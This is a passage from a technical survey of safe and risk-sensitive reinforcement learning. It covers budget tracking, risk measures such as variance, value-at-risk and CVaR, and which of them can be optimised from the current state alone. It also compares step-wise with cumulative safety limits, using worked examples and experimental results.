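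This argument doesn't need non-negative costs, so the corrected rule also handles the example where a reward of −4 is followed by +5. If the gain of 5 is certain, the least cost-to-go after the first step is −5. The sum is $4 - 5 = -1$, which is within the budget of 3, so the rule allows the step. If the gain has only a nine-in-ten chance and the reward is otherwise 0, the least cost-to-go is 0. The rule then blocks the step, since one episode in ten would end with a return of −4.

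The smallest sufficient budget $k_*(s, a)$ that Castellano and colleagues define serves the same purpose when the budget counts units of damage. MASE relies on the assumption that an emergency stop is free, which makes the least cost-to-go 0 everywhere. Sauté RL and Simmer have no explicit look-ahead, but the value that the agent learns for a state and a remaining budget includes future penalties. A well-trained agent would therefore avoid the corridor when it has 1 unit left, although it would probably have to exceed its budget there a few times to learn this.

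### Estimating what is still to come

Computing $K$ exactly requires knowing where actions lead and what they cost. If the agent underestimates $K$, it can walk into the corridor, and if it overestimates $K$, it refuses safe actions. If its estimates are off by at most $\varepsilon$, it can stay within the budget by adding $\varepsilon$ to each one. This may block every action even when a safe one exists, and the agent then needs another way to choose. To track the remaining budget, the agent must also observe each cost as it happens.

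A rule based on the worst case can be very restrictive. If the corridor's exit is free except for one time in a million, when it costs 2, then $K$ inside the corridor is still 2, and the agent with 1 unit must stay out. If every action had some tiny chance of an unlimited cost, the rule would forbid everything. A designer might then accept a small probability of overspending, but Heck and colleagues showed that even the whole history may not be enough for that kind of limit.

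Having several budgets causes another difficulty. Suppose a robot has 1 unit of fuel and 1 unit of allowed wear left, in a corridor with two exits. The first exit uses 2 units of fuel and causes no wear, and the second uses no fuel but causes 2 units of wear. The robot would have passed separate checks on fuel and wear before entering, because the least it needs of each to get out is 0. But neither exit fits both budgets. The look-ahead has to find a single course of action that satisfies all the budgets.

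## Which kinds of risk in the return can be judged step by step?

Tracking the remaining budget works when every episode must stay within a limit. A designer may instead care about the average return, its spread, or how bad the worst tenth of episodes are. Each of these is a risk measure, a number that summarises how bad a random return can be. For some risk measures the agent can find its best action from the current state alone, and for others it can't.

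### Seven measures of one small game

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives +2 or −2 with equal probability. The state at the second step does not depend on the first reward.

An agent that never gambles gets a return of +1 in half of episodes and −1 in the other half. An agent that gambles only after a loss gets +1 in 75% of episodes and −3 in the other 25%. The table gives seven measures of the return $G$ for these two policies, where $x^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

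| Measure | Formula | Never gamble | Gamble only after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $\mathbb{E}[G]$ | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | lowest possible $G$ | −1 | −3 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = -1$ | $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta G}]$ | −0.43 | −1.67 |
| Variance | $\mathbb{E}[G^2] - (\mathbb{E}[G])^2$ | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of falling below a target of 0 | $\mathbb{P}(G < 0)$ | 50% | 25% |
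| Value-at-risk, $\alpha = 25\%$ | largest $z$ with $\mathbb{P}(G < z) \le \alpha$ | −1 | 1 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, $\alpha = 25\%$ | $\max_y \left\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(y - G)^+] \right\}$ | −1 | −3 |

Exponential utility, also called entropic risk, averages $e^{\beta G}$ instead of the return $G$. If $\beta$ is negative, $e^{\beta G}$ grows exponentially as $G$ falls, so low-return episodes dominate the average. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the highest return that the agent falls short of in at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes.

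Gambling after a loss and never gambling have the same average return. Gambling after a loss is better when judged by the probability of missing the target or by the VaR, because neither depends on how far the agent falls short. Never gambling is better when judged by the worst case, the exponential utility, the variance or the CVaR.

To reach a total of at least 0 in 75% of episodes, the agent must know its first reward. A rule that doesn't depend on that reward succeeds only half the time. Always taking 0 gives a total of +1 or −1, and always gambling gives 3, 1, −1 or −3 with equal probability. Choosing at random between the two also succeeds half the time.

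### What the agent must be able to ignore

An agent that judges actions from the current state alone ignores the rewards it has already received. It also ignores what it would have done in states that this episode never reaches. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, turn these into two properties that a risk measure must have:

- Translation: if one random return ranks above another, adding the same amount to both doesn't reverse the ranking.
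- Independence: if one random return ranks above another, mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third return doesn't reverse the ranking.

The probability of missing a target fails the translation test. With a target of 0 and nothing earned so far, taking a sure 0 always meets the target, while the gamble meets it half the time. If we subtract 1 from both options, the sure option always misses the target and the gamble still meets it half the time, so the ranking reverses.

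CVaR passes the translation test, because adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the average of the worst ones. But it fails the independence test. Let $\alpha$ be 50%, and compare a sure 0 with a gamble that returns +3 or −1 with equal probability. On its own, the gamble has a CVaR of −1, so the sure 0 ranks higher. Suppose instead that the agent faces this choice in only half of its episodes and receives 10 in the others. The episodes with the choice are then the worst half, and they average 1 with the gamble and 0 without it, so the gamble ranks higher. The best action therefore depends on what happens in episodes that never reach the choice.

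Marthe and colleagues prove that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous measures that the standard step-by-step method can optimise exactly are the exponential utilities, with the expectation as the special case $\beta = 0$. (Continuous means that a small change in the distribution of returns changes the measure only a little.)

The proof uses a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which implies that any continuous measure with the independence property ranks returns by an average $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ for some function $f$. Under the translation property, shifting every return by $c$ never changes a ranking, so $f(x + c)$ must equal $a f(x) + b$ for some numbers $a > 0$ and $b$ that may depend on $c$. Among continuous functions, only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this equation for every $c$.

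The result also covers distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the whole distribution of returns from each state instead of only the average. Even then, the agent cannot optimise every measure of the return, because the distribution describes only what follows the current state, not the rewards so far or the other branches the episode could have taken.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. Marthe and colleagues show that if an agent stores each distribution as $N$ equally likely values, its estimate of the CVaR is off by at most

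$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{H^2 \Delta_R}{2N},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\Delta_R$ is the range of a single reward. With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 stored values and $\alpha = 10\%$, the error is at most 0.5. The agent can therefore measure the CVaR of its policy fairly well, even though choosing the action with the best CVaR in each state may not lead to the best policy.

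### Averages, and limits on averages

The expected return passes both tests. Rewards already received add the same number to the value of every action, and the average over several branches is the weighted average of the branch averages. This is why the ordinary Bellman equation works, with or without discounting.

Limits on an average total also allow the agent to ignore its past, provided that it may choose at random. Let $n(s,a)$ be the average number of times per episode that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Without discounting, the average return and the average total cost are

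$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

A policy affects the average return and average cost only through $n(s,a)$, the average number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. For any policy with memory, the memoryless policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $n(s,a) / \sum_{a'} n(s,a')$ has the same average counts, and so the same average return and average cost. (If the task has a fixed number of steps, the state may need to include the step number.) This explains Altman's result that, under a limit on the average cost, a randomised memoryless policy can do as well as any policy with memory.

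On the test bench, an agent that always probes three times has the same average counts as one that probes with probability 0.3 at every step, but only the second ever cracks the part. The other risk measures depend on how costs and rewards are spread over episodes, which can't be determined from the average counts.

An agent often has to act randomly to earn the most reward within an average cost budget. Suppose it acts once and can take a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1, or a safe action with neither. With an average budget of 0.3, the best policy takes the risky action 30% of the time. *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP* (Ghosh and Moharrami, 2025) describes the usual way to find such a policy, which is to subtract the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$, as Peng and colleagues do for their drones. The agent then maximises the average total of $r - \lambda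 c$, which it can do state by state, as in an ordinary problem. Here the right weight is 1, at which both actions are worth 0.

At that penalty, the agent is indifferent between taking the risk and avoiding it, so the limit, not the penalty, determines how often it should take the risk. The limit applies to the whole policy, so, as in the two-room problem, how much risk is safe in one state depends on how often the agent takes risks in the others. A state-based policy can therefore be optimal under an average limit, but certifying any one of its actions requires knowing the rest of the policy.

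### The worst case

The lowest possible return from a state also satisfies a recursion:

$$W(s) = \max_a \min_{s'} \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma W(s') \right],$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that the action can lead to. Hans and colleagues' version keeps the lowest single reward, whereas this one adds rewards up. For ten rewards of −0.9 it gives −9 without discounting.

The worst case isn't continuous, since a one-in-a-billion chance of a terrible episode lowers it as much as a certainty would, so the theorem of Marthe and colleagues doesn't cover it. The worst case still passes both tests as worded above. Adding 5 to every return adds 5 to the lowest, and mixing two returns with the same third one can turn a strict preference between them into a tie but never reverse it.

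In Heger's example with two policies, the expectation prefers one by a single point, and the worst case prefers the other by 266.

Heger also proposed a learning rule for the worst case, which García and Fernández give in their survey:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left( \hat Q(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') \right).$$

The estimate starts high and can only fall. If an action once leads to a disaster, its estimate stays low even if the disaster rarely recurs. According to the survey, Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 on a simulated cliff where actions had random outcomes, and found it extremely pessimistic.

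An agent that maximizes its worst-case return can choose each action from the current state alone. But if every episode must stay within a limit, for example by ending with a return of at least −3, the agent also has to track how much more it can lose.

### Exponential utility

Exponential utility can ignore past rewards because an exponential turns a sum into a product. If the agent has already earned $x$ and the rest of the episode brings a random amount $Z$, then

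$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta(x + Z)}\right] = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \left( e^{\beta x}\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Z}\right] \right) = x + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Z}\right].$$

The past reward $x$ again adds the same number for every action. Independence holds because $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta G}]$ is itself an average. Without discounting, the best values therefore satisfy

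$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}.$$

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 with a sure payment of 50. Both are worth 50 on average. With $\beta = -0.01$, the lottery's exponential utility is about 5.1, so the agent would exchange the lottery for a sure payment of 6. With $\beta = -0.0001$, it is about 47.7. For $\beta$ close to 0, the measure is approximately

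$$\mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}(G),$$

and as $\beta$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the worst case. A designer can therefore choose almost any degree of caution and still keep a state-based policy. But it may be hard to say which $\beta$ matches a requirement such as "at most one bankruptcy in a hundred episodes".

The recursion no longer works when rewards are discounted. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz reprint a 1976 example by Jaquette in which the agent chooses between the same two gambles every other step. The discount factor is 0.5 and $\beta$ is −1. One gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The best policy chooses the second, more cautious gamble once and the first gamble from then on. By the next choice, discounting has shrunk the possible payoffs to a quarter of their original size, so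 the agent has less reason to be cautious. The state is the same at every choice, so the agent must also know how much time has passed.

The exponential causes numerical trouble too. If an episode has a return of 200 and $\beta = -1$, then $e^{\beta G}$ is about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number to store. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained networks to predict this quantity on a pole-balancing task. The predictions and the training signal were almost zero with negative $\beta$ and exploded with positive $\beta$. Only one of the four values of $\beta$ they tried led to an optimal policy. All four did when they trained the network to predict the logarithm instead and rescaled its updates.

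Ghosh and Moharrami study an agent that maximises its average return while keeping the exponential utility of a second quantity above a floor. Each measure has its own recursion, but their weighted sum has none, and they show that a state-based policy may no longer be optimal.

For example, suppose chance first adds 0 or 1 to an agent's reserve with equal probability. The agent reaches the same state in both cases, where it either adds 1 to the reserve or takes a reward of 1. The reserve's exponential utility with $\beta = -1$ must be at least 1. An agent that remembers the first step can add to the reserve when chance added 0 and take the reward when chance added 1. The reserve then always ends at exactly 1, which meets the limit, and the average reward is 0.5. An agent without this memory must take the reward with the same probability in both cases, and the limit allows at most 27%, for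 an average reward of 0.27.

### Variance

Variance passes the translation test but fails the independence test. A sure return of 0 has a variance of 0, while a return of 4.9 or 5.1 with equal probability has a variance of 0.01. But if half of all episodes return exactly 5, the overall variance is 6.25 when the other half return 0, and 0.005 when they return 4.9 or 5.1 with equal probability.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give a two-step example of how memory can help. The agent can end the episode immediately with a reward of 0, or continue and receive 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it continues, it then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The variance of the total reward must be zero. An agent that can't see the first reward has to end the episode immediately, because continuing would leave its total uncertain. An agent that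 sees the first reward can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so its total is always 1.

Variance counts unexpectedly high returns as risk, so an agent that must keep variance low may turn down a free reward because it was lucky earlier. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision maker who has received large early rewards may even seek losses to keep the variance small. A limit on variance would therefore be a poor safeguard against bankruptcy.

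They also prove that finding a policy that meets limits on both the mean and the variance is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient general method would also solve thousands of other problems for which no efficient method is known. In their proof, half of the episodes end immediately with a return of 0. In the rest, the agent passes through a series of states, each with its own number, and must either add that number to the return or subtract it. The variance can be zero only if the additions and subtractions cancel. This is possible with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, since $1 + 2 - 3 = 0$, but not with 1, 2 and 4. Whether the agent should add or subtract in one state therefore depends on its choices in all the others.

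A running total helps but doesn't remove this difficulty. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that a randomised policy based on the time, the state and the running total can match any policy that uses the whole history. But the running total can take up to $2^n$ values after $n$ such choices. According to *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), some researchers avoid the problem by restricting the search to policies with the best possible mean. Minimising the variance among those policies is then an ordinary problem.

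### Targets and value-at-risk

The probability of missing a target is the average of a quantity that is 1 if the agent misses and 0 if it doesn't. It therefore passes the independence test, and only the rewards so far cause trouble. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) removes this trouble by adding the remaining target to the state. If the target is $z$ and the agent receives $r$, it still needs $z - r$. The lowest possible probability of falling short is then

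$$F(s,z) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, F(s', z - r),$$

where $r$ is the reward for that step. At the end, $F$ is 1 if $z$ is still positive and 0 otherwise.

In the small game with a target of 0, the agent needs at least −1 after winning the first step and +1 after losing it. Taking 0 always succeeds after a win, but after a loss it always fails, while gambling fails half the time. The policy that gambles only after a loss therefore fails 25% of the time on average.

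Conversely, the best VaR is the highest target the agent can set while missing it in at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes. One way to find it is to compute $F$ from the starting state for many targets and pick the highest target with $F \le \alpha$. In the game, the lowest probability of missing is 25% for a target of 1 and 75% for any target above 1 and up to 3, so the best VaR at 25% is 1.

### Conditional value-at-risk

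Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, solve the CVaR problem by separating it into two parts. They work with non-negative costs, so the worst episodes are those with the highest total $C$, and the aim is to make their average as low as possible. For costs, the CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_y \left\{ y + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(C - y)^+\right] \right\}.$$

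The number $y$ is a threshold, and $(C - y)^+$ is the amount by which an episode exceeds it. The policy and the threshold are both choices that lower the result, so the order of choosing doesn't matter:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_y \left\{ y + \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[(C - y)^+\right] \right\}.$$

For a fixed threshold, the inner problem is to minimise an average, which makes it independent of other branches. It still depends on the costs so far. Suppose the first step costs $c$ and the remaining steps have a discounted total of $C'$, so that $C = c + \gamma C'$. Then

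$$(C - y)^+ = (c + \gamma C' - y)^+ = \gamma \left( C' - \frac{y - c}{\gamma} \right)^+.$$

The rest of the episode is the same problem again with the new threshold $(y - c)/\gamma$, which follows the same update as the rescaled remaining budget. With $W_n(s,y)$ as the lowest average excess when $n$ steps remain,

$$W_n(s,y) = \gamma \min_a \mathbb{E}\left[ W_{n-1}\left(s', \frac{y - c}{\gamma}\right) \right], \qquad W_0(s,y) = (-y)^+.$$

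The agent solves this for each starting threshold and picks the one with the lowest CVaR. During an episode, it needs only its state and the current threshold. Unlike a hard budget, the threshold may fall below zero, but every unit below zero adds to the cost.

Bäuerle and Ott also show why an agent can choose badly when its state leaves out the threshold. In their example, the discount factor is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 50%, and the agent decides twice. Waiting has no immediate cost, but half the time it leads to a bad state, where the agent incurs a cost of 1. Otherwise the agent returns to the starting state, where it can wait again or accept a cost of 0.5.

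| Plan | Total cost | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then wait | 0 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.4 |
| Wait, then pay | 0.2 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.4 |
| Pay at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Waiting twice and waiting then paying have equal CVaR, although the payment achieves nothing, because the payment falls in the better half of the episodes, which CVaR ignores. For the final decision alone, paying has a CVaR of 0.5 and waiting has 0. So a plan that is optimal when judged from the start can contain a last step that is plainly bad when judged on its own.

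The method's practical weakness is that the threshold is continuous, so the agent must solve the problem for a range of thresholds in every state. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still uses the idea, adding the accumulated cost to the state for a class of risk measures. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the accumulated cost lies between 0 and $t$ after $t$ steps.

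### A shortcut that gives the wrong answer

Many researchers preferred to add the current risk level to the state instead, because it always lies between 0 and 1. The idea comes from another formula for CVaR, in which the CVaR of a return is the lowest average that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes, as long as no probability grows by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. One can split the adversary's changes between steps, and each split gives the next state its own risk level. A 2015 paper by Chow and colleagues used this to search for the best policy, and many later methods built on it.

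Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the search can fail no matter how finely one divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, $\alpha$ is 50% and an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 1 the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In state 2 the reward is 10.

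If the agent takes 0, the worst half of its episodes average 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of all the −50s, which make up 20% of episodes, and some of the 10s, which fill the remaining 30%. Their average is

$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14.$$

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the popular method reports 4.

The error arises because the method reverses the order of the choices. The agent should fix its policy first, and the adversary should then pick the worst probabilities for that policy. In the method, the agent instead responds to probabilities that the adversary has already fixed. In the counterexample, the adversary's best choice is then to give state 1 a weight of 0.6. At that weight, taking 0 and gambling look equally good in state 1, so the method might choose the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

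This reversal doesn't happen for a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues prove that the decomposition then gives the right CVaR. They also prove that a similar decomposition finds the best policy for VaR. Their result doesn't affect methods like Bäuerle and Ott's, which track the total itself.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the value the method computes for a policy is never below its true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also construct a problem in which no single policy based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every starting risk level, whatever algorithm one uses. This removes one of the method's main attractions, that a designer could train once and choose the degree of caution later. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

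### Applying the measure at every step

A designer can also apply a risk measure one step at a time, working from the last step back to the first. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cover such recursive measures, under which the best policy depends only on the current state. In Jaquette's example, the best policy always chooses the cautious gamble under the recursive exponential utility, but chooses it only once under the exponential utility of the whole return.

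The CVaR of an episode's total loss can differ greatly from a recursive CVaR, which applies CVaR separately at each step. Suppose each of ten steps independently brings a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and no loss otherwise. The worst 10% of episodes have an average total loss of about 2.85. A recursive 10% CVaR treats the loss at every step as certain, so it gives a total loss of 10, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Recursive CVaR is a cautious per-state rule, but it doesn't measure the average loss in the worst tenth of episodes.

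### Learning under such limits

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. When it has to learn them, researchers usually measure its regret and violation over $K$ episodes. Regret is the total expected return the agent loses compared with the best policy that meets the limit. Violation is the total amount by which its policies break the limit.

For limits on an average, Ghosh and Moharrami cite methods whose regret and violation both grow in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Their own algorithm, for a limit on exponential utility, has bounds that grow like $K^{3/4}$. They believe these are the first bounds for a risk-sensitive limit that grow more slowly than $K$. Making the bound on average violation per episode ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many episodes at the $\sqrt{K}$ rate and 10,000 times as many at the $K^{3/4}$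 rate.

Both of Ghosh and Moharrami's bounds also contain the factor

$$\frac{e^{|\beta| H} - 1}{|\beta|},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. For ten steps, this is about 17 with $\beta = -0.1$ and about 22,000 with $\beta = -1$, so a cautious limit can make the guarantee useless in practice. The algorithm adds a budget variable to the state, and the proof assumes that some policy based on this larger state is optimal. The violation is also a sum of signed differences. An episode whose policy is safer than necessary can therefore offset one whose policy breaks the limit, and the bound doesn't guarantee that any particular episode is safe.

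Limits on single steps are easier to learn. The algorithm in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* learns which actions are safe in each state and plans only among those. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, its violation is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2 A H^2,$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. If safe and unsafe actions differ clearly enough, a stronger bound applies, which grows only like a power of $\log K$.

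The agent's planning also depends on how strictly it must meet an average limit. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the agent can plan with a slightly looser limit than the real one if the designer tolerates small violations. Otherwise, it plans with a slightly tighter limit, so that errors in its estimates don't push it over the real one.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies a CVaR limit to the speed of simulated robots at each step, not to the total over an episode. For a fixed threshold $y$, the excess speed $(v - y)^+$ is an ordinary per-step cost, so the agent doesn't need a running total. The algorithm learns the threshold and the penalty for breaking the limit along with the policy, using only one episode per update. A state-based policy can therefore work with a tail measure of single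 steps, but the same measure of the return requires the agent to track what has already happened.

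## What does a limit on the total miss that a per-state limit catches?

An agent can measure its return exactly and still be heading for disaster, because a total doesn't show what happened at any single step. The return may not reflect the harm at all. Even if a separate cost records the harm, a limit on the total cost may still allow a dangerous step.

### A grid with dangerous edges

Geibel and Wysotzki give an example, on a six-by-six grid, where harm doesn't show in the return. The eleven squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is in the top-right corner, and the other is diagonally next to the bottom-left corner. The agent moves one square at a time, and with probability 0.21 it slips in a direction other than the one it chose. Reaching a goal brings a reward of 1, and every other step brings 0. Entering an error state has no penalty, but it ends the episode,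 so the agent can no longer reach a goal.

The worst-case return here is the same for careful and reckless policies, because under any policy the agent can slip at any step and end in an error state with a return of 0.

Variance is worse because it can favour the dangerous policy. Without discounting, the return is 1 when the agent reaches a goal and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of reaching a goal. A policy that runs for the edge and reaches a goal in 1% of episodes has a variance of about 0.01, while one that succeeds in 90% of episodes has a variance of 0.09. Geibel and Wysotzki likewise found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible.

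Maximising the expected return favours reaching the goals but allows too much risk on the way. Geibel and Wysotzki allowed a risk of at most 0.13 from any square. The policy with the highest expected return, 0.46 on average over the starting squares, broke this limit in two squares. In one of them, it moved the agent along the bottom edge to the nearer goal instead of away from the edge first. The policy with the lowest risk earned 0.442 and met the limit everywhere outside the error states. Their method found a policy between the two that also met the limit.

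In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank problem, the return contains no information about the danger. The reward at each step is $-(F - 0.8)^2$, where $F$ is the outflow, because the distillation column works best at an outflow of 0.8. If the agent always chooses 0.8, its return is exactly 0 in every episode, which is the best possible, so the variance is zero and the worst case equals the best. But the inflow averages 1.8 in the first two steps and 1.5 in the next two, so the tank's level rises on average from 0.4 to 0.74, just below the limit of 0.75. With the random variation they assume, the level is above the limit after these four steps in about 30% of episodes.

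They also tried a learning method by Neuneier and Mihatsch with an adjustable level of caution about the return, but changing the level made no difference on the tank.

### The same total, a different danger

A designer can avoid this problem by measuring harm with a separate cost, but a limit on the total cost can still miss a dangerous step. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every episode, and another has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. Both average 1 per episode, so a limit of 1 on the average allows both. If damage begins at a cost of 10, the first policy never does damage, but the second does serious damage in 1% of episodes.

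Requiring every episode to stay within the budget rules out the second policy, but it still doesn't limit how the cost is spread within an episode. The patient's heart in the earlier example tolerates 300 mg of a drug over the whole course but only 50 mg at a time. A check that tracks only the remaining budget would allow a single dose of 300 mg, which is within the total but six times the safe single dose.

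Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, therefore measure safety step by step. Each state has a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the step-wise violation is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(c(s_h^k) - \tau\right)^+,$$

where $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$. A safe step adds 0 to the sum, so it can't make up for an unsafe one.

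A limit on the total lets low-cost steps offset high-cost ones. Suppose an episode has ten steps, the per-step threshold is 0.5 and the budget for the total is 5. If nine steps have a cost of 0.4 and one has a cost of 1, the total is 4.6, which is within the budget. The step-wise violation is still 0.5, because one step exceeds the threshold by 0.5 and the other steps can't offset it. Some researchers count an episode's excess as zero when the episode is under budget, which stops low-cost episodes from offsetting high-cost ones, but steps can still offset each other within an episode.

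### How fast can an agent learn to avoid unsafe steps?

Xiong and colleagues assume that the agent knows no safe actions in advance. Their algorithm begins by treating every action as safe. It records the states observed after each action and deliberately underestimates the cost of each state. Before each episode, it works backwards from the states it classifies as unsafe and rules out actions that could lead to them. It also rules out actions that could lead to what Hans and colleagues call supercritical states, from which no choice of actions is guaranteed to avoid an unsafe state. As the agent learns more, the algorithm rules out more actions.

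Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T = HK$ the total number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the step-wise violation is at most of order

$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2 A H^2.$$

If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap $\Delta$, there is also a bound of $S/\Delta + S^2AH^2$, which doesn't grow with $T$. The last term in both bounds comes from transitions the agent hasn't seen before. These occur at most $S^2AH$ times, and after each one the agent may visit unsafe states for the rest of the episode.

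With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the surprise term is 4 million. Each step adds at most 1 to the violation, so the bound is no help until the agent has taken several million steps. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect the first few thousand episodes.

An agent that starts without knowing the dangers can't both learn to do well in every problem and always avoid unsafe states. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most 1/24 of the largest possible regret in every problem, then its expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in some problem.

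In the experiments, the algorithm's reward approached the highest that a policy can get without ever entering an unsafe state. Three algorithms that limit the average total settled instead on policies with a low expected violation.

### One long violation or many short ones

Step-wise violation adds up the excesses whether or not they occur in consecutive steps, which matters for some kinds of harm. For example, a person may tolerate short exposures to fumes with fresh air in between, but not one long exposure of the same total length.

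Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each training episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost by the length of the episode. They keep the highest value from each batch of one or more episodes that an algorithm collects between updates. They then average the worst 10% of these values separately for each third of training.

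They tested five algorithms on several tasks. In one, called Circle2D, the agent has 50 steps to get as close as possible to the centre of a circular forbidden zone, and each step in the zone costs 1. The best position outside the zone is in a corridor cut into its far side. In another, a point-shaped robot earns reward by circling quickly but must not leave a bounded area. These are some of the results, each averaged over three runs:

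| Task and algorithm | Average cost per training step | EMCC, last third of training | Average cost per episode after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, hardest level: CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.3 |
| Circle2D, hardest level: WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Circle2D, hardest level: TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.19 | 9.0 |
| Point robot: TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.58 | 74.7 |
| Point robot: SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.21 | 182.4 |

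The cost budget was 5 per episode in Circle2D and 25 for the point robot. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods limit the average total cost, while WCSAC limits the average over the worst half of episodes (a CVaR limit).

In Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had the same average cost during training. But late in training, the worst episodes with WCSAC had about 25 unsafe steps in a row, compared with about 10 for CPO. The average cost doesn't show this difference, and the final policies don't either, since WCSAC ended with almost no cost and CPO ended above the cost limit.

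EMCC can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in Circle2D because it learned to cross the forbidden zone by the shortest route. Each crossing took only nine unsafe steps, but the agent crossed in nearly every episode and exceeded the budget each time. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost.

Differences in batch size also make some comparisons unfair. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten or twenty episodes per batch, while WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The highest of twenty values tends to be higher than a single value, so TRPO-Lagrangian's poor result on the point robot may partly reflect its batch size. Batch size can't explain CPO's advantage over WCSAC, because CPO's batches were larger.

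EMCC is a metric for evaluating training, and Eckel and colleagues leave its use as a training objective to future work. A check that limited consecutive unsafe steps would need a count of the unsafe steps in the current streak, which is again a record of the past.

### State-wise and cumulative methods on the same tests

On shared tests, methods with state-wise limits sometimes do much better than methods that limit a total and sometimes much worse, although they should do better if single steps are the danger. In the speed-limit tasks of Li and colleagues, the method with the fewest violations and the one with by far the most both used state-wise limits.

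Li and colleagues also ran three simulated flying tasks, two with quadrotors and one with an F-16 aircraft. Each method predicted from which starting states its policy would stay safe, and they checked these predictions by running the policies. CAL, which limits the average total cost, accepted more unsafe starting states than any other method on all three tasks. Their state-wise method predicted most reliably on two of the tasks. On the third, where the quadrotor had to keep flying close to the edge of its permitted altitude band, another state-wise method, RESPO, predicted more reliably and accepted more states.

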